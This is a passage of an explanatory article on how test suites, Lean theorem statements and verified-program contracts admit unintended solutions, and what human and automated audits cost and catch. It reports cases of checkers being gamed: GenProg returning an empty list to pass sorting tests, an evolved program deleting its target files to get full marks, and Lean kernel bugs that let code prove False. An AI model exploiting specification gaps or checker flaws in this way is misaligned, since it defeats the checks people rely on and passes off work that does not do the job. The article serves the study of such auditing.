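# How cheaply human review and automated checks catch unintended solutions to formal specifications

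## What an unintended solution is and how the cost of catching one is measured

A formal specification is a condition precise enough for a computer to check. Programmers write specifications as test suites, or as contracts that state what a program may assume about its input and must guarantee about its output. Mathematicians write them as theorem statements for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs step by step. A specification gives the person, search algorithm or language model looking for a solution an exact target, but that target may differ from what the people who wrote it wanted. A program can then pass every test, or a proof can pass the proof assistant's checks, and still fail to do the job. Researchers in program repair, formal verification and machine learning have built checks to catch these unintended solutions, and their studies record part of what the checks cost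 and how many unintended solutions they miss.

Suppose the specification for a routine that sorts numbers requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that condition, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection, describes a real case from MIT Lincoln Labs. Researchers there gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a tool that repairs software by evolving changes to its code, along with tests of whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list.

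The ordering condition is the specification here, and the program that runs the tests and reports the result is the checker. A routine that sorts the list is an intended solution. The routine that returns an empty list is an unintended solution because the checker accepts it but it does not do what the specification's writers wanted. An intended solution can differ from the one they would have written. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in code from the developers' own fix. Calling a solution unintended implies nothing about motive. GenProg selected for changes that passed more tests, and the empty list passed them all.

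Program repair uses different terms for the same things. A plausible patch is a code change that passes all the available tests, and an overfitting patch is a plausible patch that does not correctly fix the bug. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on judging patches with machine learning, counts a patch as correct only if it behaves the same as the fix the developer intended.

### Two routes to a wrong acceptance

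A working checker accepts every solution that meets the specification and no others. An unintended solution is always one that the checker accepts. If it also meets the specification, the specification is at fault because it demands less than its authors meant, or something different, and someone who knows what they wanted needs to rewrite it. If it doesn't meet the specification, the checker has made a mistake and needs debugging.

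In the sorting example, where a test suite serves as the specification, the fault is in the specification because the tests omit the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a case where the checker failed. Evolving programs earned marks for matching target output stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran, and the test function, with nothing to compare against, gave full marks to that program and all the others. Wu and colleagues describe a more ordinary kind of checker error in an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Repairs to the code that reads test logs changed the recorded verdict on 64 patches in one subset and 79 in another, overlapping subset, even though the tests had not changed.

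*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example of an unintended solution to a theorem statement from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems written for the proof assistant Lean. One problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, and an early formal version expressed "smallest" by assuming that no smaller number was a period. Under the formal definition, zero is a period of every sequence, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish the problem without doing any combinatorics. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. It is one kind of misformalisation, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim it should express.

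A proof checker can also accept a proof it should reject. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug in the kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program running inside Lean could make the kernel accept a proof of any proposition, including False. Seven weeks later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed fixes for three more kernel bugs, which testers had found with AI.

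Program contracts fail along both routes too. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, a library that keeps copies of a service synchronized across several servers and comes with a machine-checked proof. They changed seven lines so that the library no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the altered version still verified because the contract did not require each request to take effect exactly once. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and had not aimed to guarantee this property. Fonseca and colleagues still called the omission a bug because applications generally expect the property. The same program can therefore be an intended or an unintended solution, depending on whose intentions are used to judge it.

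They also found a checker error in IronFleet's build tool, which ran the verifier on each file and searched the output for a summary line. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier still printed a summary showing no errors, followed by a notice of the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood.

When the proof assistant Lean accepts a theorem, its kernel has checked a derivation of that exact formal statement from the definitions and axioms in force. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative Lean project, describes the reliability of such a proof as conditional on the kernel being correct. Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*). Anyone can write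 a complicated formula and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and a proof of that formula may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis (Lean community, *Did you prove it?*). For untrusted proofs, Lean's manual recommends a stricter procedure that compares the theorem with a trusted copy of its statement and runs several independently written kernels. According to the manual, even this procedure assumes that the trusted statement contains no human error.

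### Base rate, catch rate and loss rate

Once a checker has accepted some solutions, someone may apply a further check, such as more tests, an automatic filter or a human reader. Three numbers describe how well it works. The base rate b is the share of accepted solutions that are unintended, before the further check. The catch rate c is the share of unintended solutions that the further check rejects. The loss rate l is the share of intended solutions that it rejects.

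Start with N accepted solutions. Of these, bN are unintended, and the check leaves b(1 − c)N of them standing. The other (1 − b)N are intended, and (1 − b)(1 − l)N of those survive. Dividing the intended survivors by all survivors, N cancels, and the share of intended solutions among those that pass is

(1 − b)(1 − l) / [(1 − b)(1 − l) + b(1 − c)].

Suppose a checker accepts 1,000 solutions, 200 of them unintended, so that b is 20%. Suppose also that the further check catches 80% of the unintended solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of the intended ones. It then rejects 160 unintended solutions and 80 intended ones, leaving 760. Of these, 720 are intended, which raises the intended share from 80% to about 95%.

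The formula is simpler to use with odds. A check multiplies the ratio of intended to unintended solutions by (1 − l)/(1 − c), which in the example is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so odds of 4 to 1 become 18 to 1. If c equals l, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however many solutions the check rejects. The factors of two checks can be multiplied only if the second check catches and loses the same shares of the solutions that survive the first as it would have without the first. A common reason it may not, according to Wu and colleagues, is that a newly generated test can rest on the same misreading of the task that produced the bad patch.

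Base rates differ widely between settings. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026), 690 of 819 plausible patches from ten traditional repair tools were overfitting, a base rate of 84%. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser indication for formal contracts. The researchers had language models write programs together with machine-checked proofs, then inspected a small random sample of the successes. They judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. These shares of faulty specifications do not give b directly, because a solver may still produce the intended solution even when a weak specification would let an unintended one through.

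Catch rates are easy to misread in the repair literature because repair studies often treat "correct" as the positive class, as Williams and colleagues do. "Recall" then means the share of correct patches that a tool keeps, which is 1 − l. They call the catch rate "negative recall" and the survival share from the formula above "precision". Invalidator, a tool that judges patches by running the patched program, had a recall of 0.92 and a negative recall of 0.35 on 798 of these patches. A reader who took 0.92 for the catch rate would expect about one overfitting patch in twelve to slip through, but about two in three did. With b at 0.84, c at 0.35 and l at 0.08, the formula gives a survival share of 0.21, which matches the reported precision, compared with 0.16 without any filter.

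The denominator of a catch rate should include only solutions known to be wrong. DiffTGen, a tool that generates tests to tell a patch apart from a reference version, exposed 39 of 79 suspect patches. That fraction is not a catch rate because, as Wu and colleagues note, nobody had first established that all 79 were wrong.

### What detection costs

The cost of a check has five parts: reviewers' time, computing, building an oracle, handling false alarms, and the harm done by unintended solutions the check misses.

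People usually think of the cost as reviewers' time. Williams and colleagues measure it by counting how many patches a developer has to inspect before reaching a correct one. The natural comparison is with a developer who reads the patches in random order. That can be quick, because in the experiment behind most of their data, the median number of distinct patches per tool and bug was two after three hours. Hours of review also differ in the expertise they require. For a theorem not already stated in Lean's mathematical library, the Lean community wants a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, and few people qualify.

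Each run uses little computing time, but it takes that time from other work on the same machines. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which larger test suites reduced overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct fixes the repair tool found, because running the tests took time the tool could have spent searching.

An oracle is any source of right answers that a solution's behaviour can be checked against. It may be a reference program, a second set of tests or a person who knows the requirements, and somebody has to supply it. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, studied repairs to 998 small student programs and needed two independent test suites for each of the six assignments. The course instructor wrote one from the assignment text. The researchers generated the other from a reference solution with an automatic tool, and added tests by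 hand where the tool fell short. This work is done once per specification, so the effort per solution depends on how many solutions share the oracle.

False alarms cost money whether or not anyone reviews the rejected solutions. If nobody does, the good ones among them are lost. Wu and colleagues cite a filter on generated patches with a recall of 20%, which means it discarded four-fifths of the patches that would have passed the benchmark. If somebody does review them, this takes time and may not settle whether a solution is correct. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, researchers inspected 77 patches whose behaviour differed suspiciously from the reference, and classed 22 as incorrect, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain.

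Missed solutions make up a share b(1 − c) of everything the checker accepted. The harm they do depends on where people use them, and none of the three rates measures it, because c counts every catch equally. A server that processes a request twice may do little harm if the request reads a web page, but a lot if it moves money.

### The claim that exploitation is a minor nuisance

One view of all this is relaxed. Solvers will sometimes exploit a gap in a specification, someone will notice, and the authors will close the gap and carry on. Spelled out, the view rests on three premises:

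1. Detection is cheap per solution.
2. Few harmful cases escape.
3. A flaw, once found, is cheaply repaired for good.

The first premise is about the first four costs listed, averaged over the solutions being checked. The second is about b(1 − c), weighted by harm, so a high catch rate supports it only if the base rate is low enough or the missed cases are mild.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* comes close to stating the third premise. After the GenProg stories, it reports that changing the fitness function, the score that guides the evolution, or forbidding certain behaviours "eventually outwitted" the evolving programs in every case. Two other anecdotes in the same collection show why the premise needs the words "for good". In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous exploited the fact that food and poison always alternated. The researchers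 randomised the order and the problem went away. In the other, a researcher wanted creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, but some evolved into tall, motionless towers. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and evolution produced creatures on a long pole that toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

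The same check must also have both the low cost and the high catch rate. A reviewer who spends a minute on each solution will probably miss more unintended solutions than a reviewer who spends a day, so a low cost measured on a quick check and a high catch rate measured on a slow one do not together support the claim.

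## Auditing a theorem statement before anyone tries to prove it

A fault in a theorem statement affects every proof of it, so an auditor who finds the fault early does the work once instead of examining each proof later. Auditors usually run mechanical checks first, then have a language model compare the formal statement with the original problem, and finally ask a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics to review it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend this order because the mechanical checks take little effort and the model can point the reviewer to doubtful places. Most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks, sets of formal statements that researchers use to measure how many theorems a machine can prove.

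### Common faults in Lean statements

A Lean statement gives its variables and assumptions in brackets, then a colon, then the conclusion. This one is a shortened form of an example that Ammanamanchi and colleagues put in their instructions to a language model:

```lean
theorem find_day (t : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2 := sorry
```

Here t is a natural number from 1 to 6, and the claim is that the expression equals 160 exactly when t is 2. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In ordinary arithmetic the claim is true, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction between them stops at zero. At t = 2 Lean evaluates 4 − 24 as 0 and the whole expression as 180, so the statement is false. Making t an integer by writing `t : ℤ` fixes it.

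Lean's natural numbers also include zero, which the phrase "every positive integer" excludes. A problem in FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level, concerns a sequence whose terms a_d sum to 2ⁿ over all divisors d of n. The formal version assumes this for every natural number n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this as a failure to exclude n = 0, but it also makes the whole statement vacuous. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, gives zero an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the assumption amounts to 0 = 1. The contradiction is easier to see in another statement, where `StrictMono a` makes a list of numbers strictly increasing while `a n = a 0` makes the last number equal to the first.

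Division by zero causes trouble because Lean gives it the value zero instead of leaving it undefined. One textbook exercise is to prove that (Σ aⱼbⱼ)² is at most (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j), with j running from 1 to n. The Lean version numbers the terms from 0. The j = 0 term is zero in both sums on the right, because it is multiplied by zero in one and divided by zero in the other, but a₀b₀ remains on the left. With a single term and a₀ = b₀ = 1, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0.

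A missing condition can make a statement false or far too easy to prove. A CombiBench problem takes 997 points in the plane, colours the midpoint of every pair red, and requires a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first formal version described the points as `points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ`. This was false because it allowed all the points to coincide, leaving only one midpoint. A later version added `Function.Injective points` to make the points distinct. An exercise in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate textbook problems, was to show that a group of a certain size has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing its size. The formal version, `∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal`, was too easy because it didn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 and the one-element subgroup are enough.

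Translators also drop parts of a problem. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad has two parts: prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and determine when equality holds. In miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems, common versions of the Lean statement include only the inequality. A later version adds that equality holds exactly when `a = b ∧ b = c`.

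Only the faults that make a statement vacuous or weaker than intended can produce an unintended solution. A false statement has no proof, so nobody can exploit it, though it wastes a prover's time and lowers its score.

### Mechanical checks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote twelve static checkers, small programs that search a Lean statement for risky patterns. When the subtraction checker finds a − b between natural numbers, it checks for a guard, here the condition b ≤ a, without which the result may be cut off at zero. It tries to prove the guard from the statement's own assumptions, using three of Lean's automatic procedures. The procedure `assumption` looks for the guard among the assumptions as written, `simp` simplifies it with known facts from the library, and `omega` does linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The checker reports a finding only if all three fail.

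Suppose a statement contains n − 1 and assumes 0 < n. The guard is 1 ≤ n, which follows from the assumption, so the checker reports nothing. In the example with t above, the guard is 12t ≤ t², which is false for every t from 1 to 6, so all three procedures fail and the checker flags the subtraction. The same method works for division, where the guard is that the divisor isn't zero, and for square roots and logarithms. The procedures prove about 60% of the guards that hold. The rest become false alarms, typically because the guard is part of a definition, such as a type that contains only positive numbers.

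A few checkers can do more than warn. One searches small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. A third looks for `axiom` declarations, which make Lean accept a claim without proof and so let a solver "prove" the claim by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend turning off a Lean setting that converts an undeclared name into a new variable, because the setting lets a typo change a statement without warning.

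They ran the checkers on five benchmarks. Several of these circulate in more than one version, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 statements. It produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of these carried what the researchers call a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous. Adding up the variants of each benchmark gives these totals:

| Benchmark | Variants | Statements | Findings | Certified defects |
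|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Dividing the findings or the defects by the number of statements does not give an error rate. Two of the miniF2F variants contain the same statements, sorted differently into training and test sets, so their 74 findings count twice. One statement can trigger several checkers, which is why ProverBench has more findings than statements. A finding without a certificate is only a warning, and the subtraction or division it flags may be harmless. Even among the 398, half (199) appear to be `axiom` declarations in ProverBench, which are a hazard to anyone running the benchmark but don't show that a statement is false or vacuous. None of these counts includes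 faults that a checker cannot detect, such as a missing second half of a problem.

To measure how certified defects affect test scores, the researchers took 20 defective statements from four of the benchmarks, corrected them by hand, and ran two proving models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were all unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In this sample, the defects found by the mechanical checks had lowered scores by making problems impossible, and none allowed an unintended solution.

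### Language-model audits

A language model can discard some of the checkers' false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 55 warnings from ProverBench that they had labelled themselves, 42 of them real and 13 false. GPT-5.2 discarded 10 of the 13 false alarms, but also 7 of the 42 real faults. Its accuracy was 82%, at a cost of $0.18. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 83% for $0.09. Treating every warning as real would have been right 76% of the time, so filtering improved accuracy modestly at very low cost.

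Across all of ProverBench, the filter cut 427 warnings to 277, and the researchers report that it kept every known real fault. Both claims are hard to reconcile with their other results. Their main count has only 370 findings of all kinds in ProverBench, and GPT-5.2 dropped seven real faults in the labelled sample from the same benchmark.

A model can also look for differences in meaning, which static checkers miss. In what the researchers call the semantic audit, a model received the informal problem, the Lean statement, a description of one type of fault and three worked examples, and had to answer whether that fault was present. It made 552 yes-or-no judgements, one for each of six types of fault in each of 92 problems. The researchers chose the problems because community reports or corrected versions had already shown where the faults were, so they were not a random sample.

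GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning caught 91% of the faults (recall 0.91), at a cost of $6.86. Of its flags, 24% pointed to a real fault (precision 0.24), so it raised about three false alarms for every correct flag.

That ratio depends on how common faults are. The reported recall, precision and accuracy (54.6%) together imply that about 84 of the 552 judgements, or 15%, involved a real fault. The model caught about 77 of those and raised about 243 false alarms, so it flagged roughly 52% of the judgements where no fault was known. If a share f of judgements involve a real fault, and the model behaves the same way elsewhere, the number of false alarms per real fault is

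0.52(1 − f) / 0.91f.

At f = 15%, there are about 3 false alarms for each genuine fault flagged. At 5% there are 11, and at 1% there are 57. Readers checking a carefully prepared library would therefore face a much worse ratio than in this test set. The true ratio may be somewhat better at every level, because a genuine fault that nobody had reported would have counted as a false alarm.

Even at three to one, the audit doesn't reduce the reading by much. It raised about 320 flags on 92 statements, or between three and four per statement, so a reader who follows them up will open most of the statements. If each flag took five minutes to settle, the job would take about 27 hours, while the model cost $6.86. The unflagged judgements are more useful, because the model missed a fault in only about 8 of those 232. A reader short of time could reasonably skip those questions.

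Cheaper models did nearly as well. Gemini Flash without extended reasoning had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.28 for $0.48, about half a cent per problem. All the models were much better at detecting a missing or wrong condition than a translation that changed the logic of the problem.

Another kind of model check translates the formal statement back into English and has a second model compare the result with the original. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) applied this check to miniF2F problems that the translation model Herald had turned into Lean. The automated judge accepted about 97% of the translations, while Lean experts accepted about 66%. The comparison may be slightly uneven, because Herald made up to 128 attempts at each problem and the experts read only the first one that compiled. With a single attempt per problem, the judge accepted 50% of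 the test problems and the experts accepted 55%. An automated judge can evidently err in either direction depending on the set-up, so someone has to compare its verdicts with those of human readers before trusting them.

### Human readers

Ospanov and colleagues also read all of miniF2F themselves, comparing each Lean statement with its informal version and with the original competition problem if there was one. They found discrepancies in more than half of the 488 problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen statements were unprovable, and another 169 were easier than the problems they represented. The researchers classed 81 of these easier statements as "excessively simplified". They released the corrected set as miniF2F-v2, in two versions. One supplies the answers in the problem statement, and the other keeps the competition format, in which the solver must first find the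 answer.

Their results also give a rough base rate for unintended solutions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved about 179 of the 244 test problems in the original benchmark (73.4%). The statements in 37 of those proofs were excessively simplified, so about a fifth of the model's proofs established something much easier than the competition problem. When the researchers restored the full difficulty of those problems, the number the model proved fell from 37 to 27.

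These errors persisted for years in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark released in 2021. Papers corrected a few statements at a time, and Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, point out that another team was still reporting new errors, in five theorems, in April 2025. Yousefzadeh and Cao blame incentives, since researchers get credit for a higher score but little for checking statements by hand.

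Mechanical checks would not have replaced human review. In an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, the static checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified 13 defects, while human readers corrected 300 or more statements. The human audit may also have missed some defects, because the checkers certified eight in each version of miniF2F-v2, three of them by counterexample. But Ospanov and colleagues say they provide a formal proof of every statement, and a statement cannot have both a proof and a counterexample, so either one of the two claims is wrong or they concern different copies of the files.

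ProofNet also has a human-corrected version, ProofNet#. The checkers certified five defects in the original and one in the corrected set. Repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested, as expected if some earlier successes had depended on the weaker wording.

Readers must also judge whether a mismatch matters, and experts can get this wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' leading example of a missing hypothesis is a ProofNet exercise about linear maps. The textbook assumes a finite-dimensional vector space, but the Lean version doesn't. The researchers write that the theorem needs this assumption, but it holds in any dimension because Lean's logic includes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace has a complement.

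The most careful published audit of research mathematics is much smaller. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers published in that journal since 2020. They first graded all 207 eligible papers by how hard the main result would be to state in Lean, and 36 of the 50 they chose came from the easiest of five grades. They reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper, and asked the paper's authors about anything unclear in it.

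They brought in language models only after this. Claude Fable 5 audited every file, then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. They told the models to look for subtle errors in the statements and their underlying definitions. They also encouraged them to test special cases and look for a short proof or disproof, since finding either would suggest a fault. The models could propose changes directly, and people reviewed them afterwards.

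For 32 of the 50 papers, the models found nothing of mathematical significance. For seven, they found an assumption missing from the published paper, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false as printed. For the remaining 11, they found mistakes in the Lean statement. So at least 22% of the statements were still wrong after an expert team had written and reviewed them, and these were mostly the statements that were easiest to write. Browning and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 mistakes made a theorem easier, or how many of the models' suggestions were false alarms. Without the false-alarm count, we can't tell whether these newer models have higher precision than GPT-5.2, which measured 0.24.

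They fixed the mistakes before releasing the dataset in August 2026, and report that nobody has found another since. By 2 October, people had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those proofs show that the 40 statements are true, but some could still be weaker than the theorems they were meant to express.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the review process for a growing library of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of which are open research problems. Google DeepMind hosts the library, and outside contributors help write it. AI tools now help write most new submissions, and someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every submission. Reviewers use language models to compare each statement with its source, and they run AlphaProof, an automated prover, on submissions before accepting them. Contributors who introduce a new definition should also supply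 small lemmas that test it. Such test and supporting lemmas make up 36% of the library.

The lemmas are meant to catch errors like one in a definition of polynomials with odd coefficients. The definition required an odd coefficient at every position i (`∀ i, Odd (f.coeff i)`). All coefficients above a polynomial's degree are zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The correction restricts i to positions up to the degree.

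Checking continues after a statement enters the library. Automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and most of what they find turns out to be misformalisation, including readings of Erdős's problems that he did not intend. The maintainers have classified 291 corrected misformalisations. About 87% were errors in translating a clear source into Lean, and the rest came from unstated conventions or mistakes in the source. Browning and colleagues report 511 merged fixes for the same library, so the two papers evidently count differently.

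In a later audit, the maintainers rechecked 100 statements drawn at random from the part of the library that excludes open problems, and found that 14 did not match their source. Seven of the mismatches were minor and left a problem at least as hard as the original. Four statements were unprovable. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial proof. The 14 are a lower bound, and the sample was an easy one, since 43 of the 100 statements were test or supporting lemmas. This suggests that a reviewed library still contains a fair number of wrong statements, but only a few that a prover could exploit.

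### Reader hours and lasting repairs

Neither the two benchmark audits nor the Annals and Formal Conjectures papers report how many hours people spent reading. Browning and colleagues say that formalising their 50 statements took ten months, but that is calendar time for a team that was also adding definitions to Mathlib. Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate, but did not measure, that one person who knows Lean could write formal proofs for every problem in miniF2F in several months. If that means three to six months of full-time work, the average is one to two hours per problem. The time would vary widely between problems, since the proof of one Olympiad problem in the set runs to more than 1,200 lines. Writing the proofs would have exposed all the unprovable statements, but would not by itself have exposed the simplified ones, which are easier to prove than the real problems.

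A correction also has to reach the people who use the statement. At least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use, some with corrections that others lack, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify which one they tested. New versions of Lean and Mathlib can also change what an old statement means, or stop it from compiling. To keep results comparable despite such changes, the maintainers of Formal Conjectures never alter a numbered release, so a known fault stays in the old release and is corrected only in the next one.

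## Auditing the specification of a verified program

A program contract's precondition states what is assumed about the input, and its postcondition states what is guaranteed about the output. Most proofs that a program meets its contract also rely on assumptions about the environment, which is everything around the verified code, such as the network, the disk and any attacker. Unlike an auditor of a theorem statement, someone auditing a contract often has a program to run, alter and compare with what the contract requires.

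Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common. Here is a simplified version of the contract, with the laziest program that meets it:

```dafny
method Common(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
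{
  result := [];
}
```

The word `ensures` introduces the postcondition. There is no precondition, so the program must work for any two lists. The postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both lists, so an empty result trivially satisfies it, just as the empty list satisfied the sorting tests. Replacing `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("exactly when") fixes the contract, because every common element must then appear in the result.

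### Checking for trivial passes

Vacuity detection checks whether a property holds for a trivial reason. It comes from model checking, an automatic way of verifying hardware and protocols. Suppose the property is that every request eventually gets a reply. A system that can never receive a request satisfies it trivially. To detect this, a vacuity checker replaces the reply with something that can never happen and checks the property again. A system that can receive requests will now fail. If the system still passes, the original result did not depend on the reply.

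In the Dafny example, the checker would replace `x in a && x in b` with `false`, so that the postcondition requires an empty result. The lazy program still passes, which exposes it. But a correct program would fail the altered test, so the checker would not flag the contract, even though it is just as weak. A program that returned only one of the common elements would also go undetected. Vacuity detection can therefore miss a weak contract when the program does at least part of what was intended.

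Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* describes two extreme cases in which any program meets the contract. Either no input can satisfy the precondition, or every output satisfies the postcondition. Some verifiers look for such faults automatically. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of its verifier's documentation, lists a check for rules that exclude every possible case and another for assertions that are always true. Fonseca and colleagues found an assertion that was always true in a test program for Chapar, a verified database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The assertion was supposed to check that a photo had arrived, but it only repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail.

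Vacuity can have serious consequences. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in January 2022 Notional Finance found that someone could spend the same money twice in its deployed, verified smart contract. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed it. Many vacuous passes are harmless, though. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) notes that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a lot of computation, and that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, so users may wait a long time for warnings that don't interest them.

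Goldweber and colleagues built a check that needs much less compute and reads the contract without running the verifier. It raises its most serious warning if the postcondition doesn't refer to the input or leaves the output completely unconstrained, and a milder one if the postcondition constrains only part of the output. The sorting contract that requires only an ordered output would trigger the serious warning because it doesn't refer to the input. The Dafny contract above refers to both lists and the result, so it would pass.

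This simple check led Goldweber and colleagues to five faults in three of the six real verified systems they examined. Two were in an Amazon encryption library. The contracts for its main encryption and decryption methods would have accepted a program that returned a single zero byte whatever the input. The library's code appeared correct, so the fault had done no harm yet, but a later change could have broken the code without causing the proof to fail. One of the five faults was obvious from the warning, and the other four each took less than an hour to confirm.

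### Changing the contract or the program

Mutation testing makes small changes and checks whether the proof still succeeds. IronSpec, a tool from Goldweber and colleagues, makes these changes to the contract. It alters one operator or name at a time, discards changes that only weaken the contract, and reruns the existing proof on the rest. If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than its contract requires, and a person must decide whether the contract should have required the extra behaviour.

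This method depends on how much the existing proof establishes. Changing `==>` to `<==>` in the contract for the common-elements task makes the contract stronger. A correct program still meets it, but Amaral and colleagues point out that the proof then needs another loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. The old proof fails without that invariant, so IronSpec would discard the change even though it repairs the contract.

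Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of the 25 changes that survived in three real systems to be false alarms. Three more pointed to an unused part of a specification, and the remaining nine led to two faults, one in each of two systems. The proportion of false alarms across all their experiments was lower, 13 of 61, because the other 36 surviving changes came from small examples with known faults and included no false alarms. The computing took between four minutes and just over three hours per target on a cluster of 21 servers. A person took one to two hours to find and confirm one of the faults, in a verified file server, and spent most of that time understanding the system.

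Amaral and colleagues' tool, MutDafny, instead introduces a small error into the program and checks whether Dafny still verifies it against the original contract. In the common-elements program, it can delete the block that adds an element to the result. The program then always returns an empty list but still verifies, which shows that the contract is too weak.

Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 altered programs from 794 Dafny files. Of these, 30,459 still verified, including 11,035 with the change in a method that had a postcondition. One person read all 284 programs in this last group that came from 24 randomly chosen files. The reading took eight hours and uncovered five weak contracts, or one every 1.6 hours. Of the 284 programs, 77 revealed these weak contracts, 157 behaved exactly like their originals, and the reader could not classify the other 50. At the same speed, reading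 all 11,035 would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to use their tool on new code as they write it, so that only a few altered programs need review at a time.

Goldweber and colleagues changed contracts rather than programs because they expected program changes to raise more false alarms. A computer can often prove that one contract is weaker than another, but it cannot always tell whether two programs behave the same. About two-thirds of the program changes that Amaral and colleagues could classify were harmless, compared with about half of the contract changes in Goldweber and colleagues' real systems. These figures fit the expectation, though the gap is modest and the samples are small.

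Program changes can also be hard to find by chance. Fonseca and colleagues tried to rediscover their seven-line change to IronFleet with a tool that randomly disables pieces of code. The change had removed IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests without breaking the proof. Several matching changes had to occur together, so the tool needed an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function they targeted.

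### Testing a contract on known answers

An auditor can also test a contract directly by checking that, for a given input, it accepts a correct output and rejects wrong ones. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) automate this for Lean contracts in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*. For each test case, their system checks that the precondition allows the input and the postcondition accepts the expected output. It then searches for other outputs that the postcondition accepts, first by trying random values and then by making small changes to the expected output, such as flipping true to false or deleting an element from a list.

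Given the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3], the right answer to the common-elements task is [2]. Deleting its only element gives an empty list, which the weak contract also accepts, so the test exposes the fault. The method assumes that each input has only one right answer. If two lists share two elements and either order is acceptable, the method will wrongly flag a correct contract.

Feng and colleagues audited the reference contracts of VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks that test whether language models can write verified programs. Random testing on one laptop found 13 faults in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER within a day. The 13 in VERINA took only 9 minutes of testing to find. Checking by proof whether each reference contract was equivalent to a newly written one took about 8 hours, and raised the number of known faults in VERINA from 13 to 16. Both methods may have missed other faults.

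The studies that count weak contracts differ in what they audited and how:

| Study | Contracts audited | Check | Too weak |
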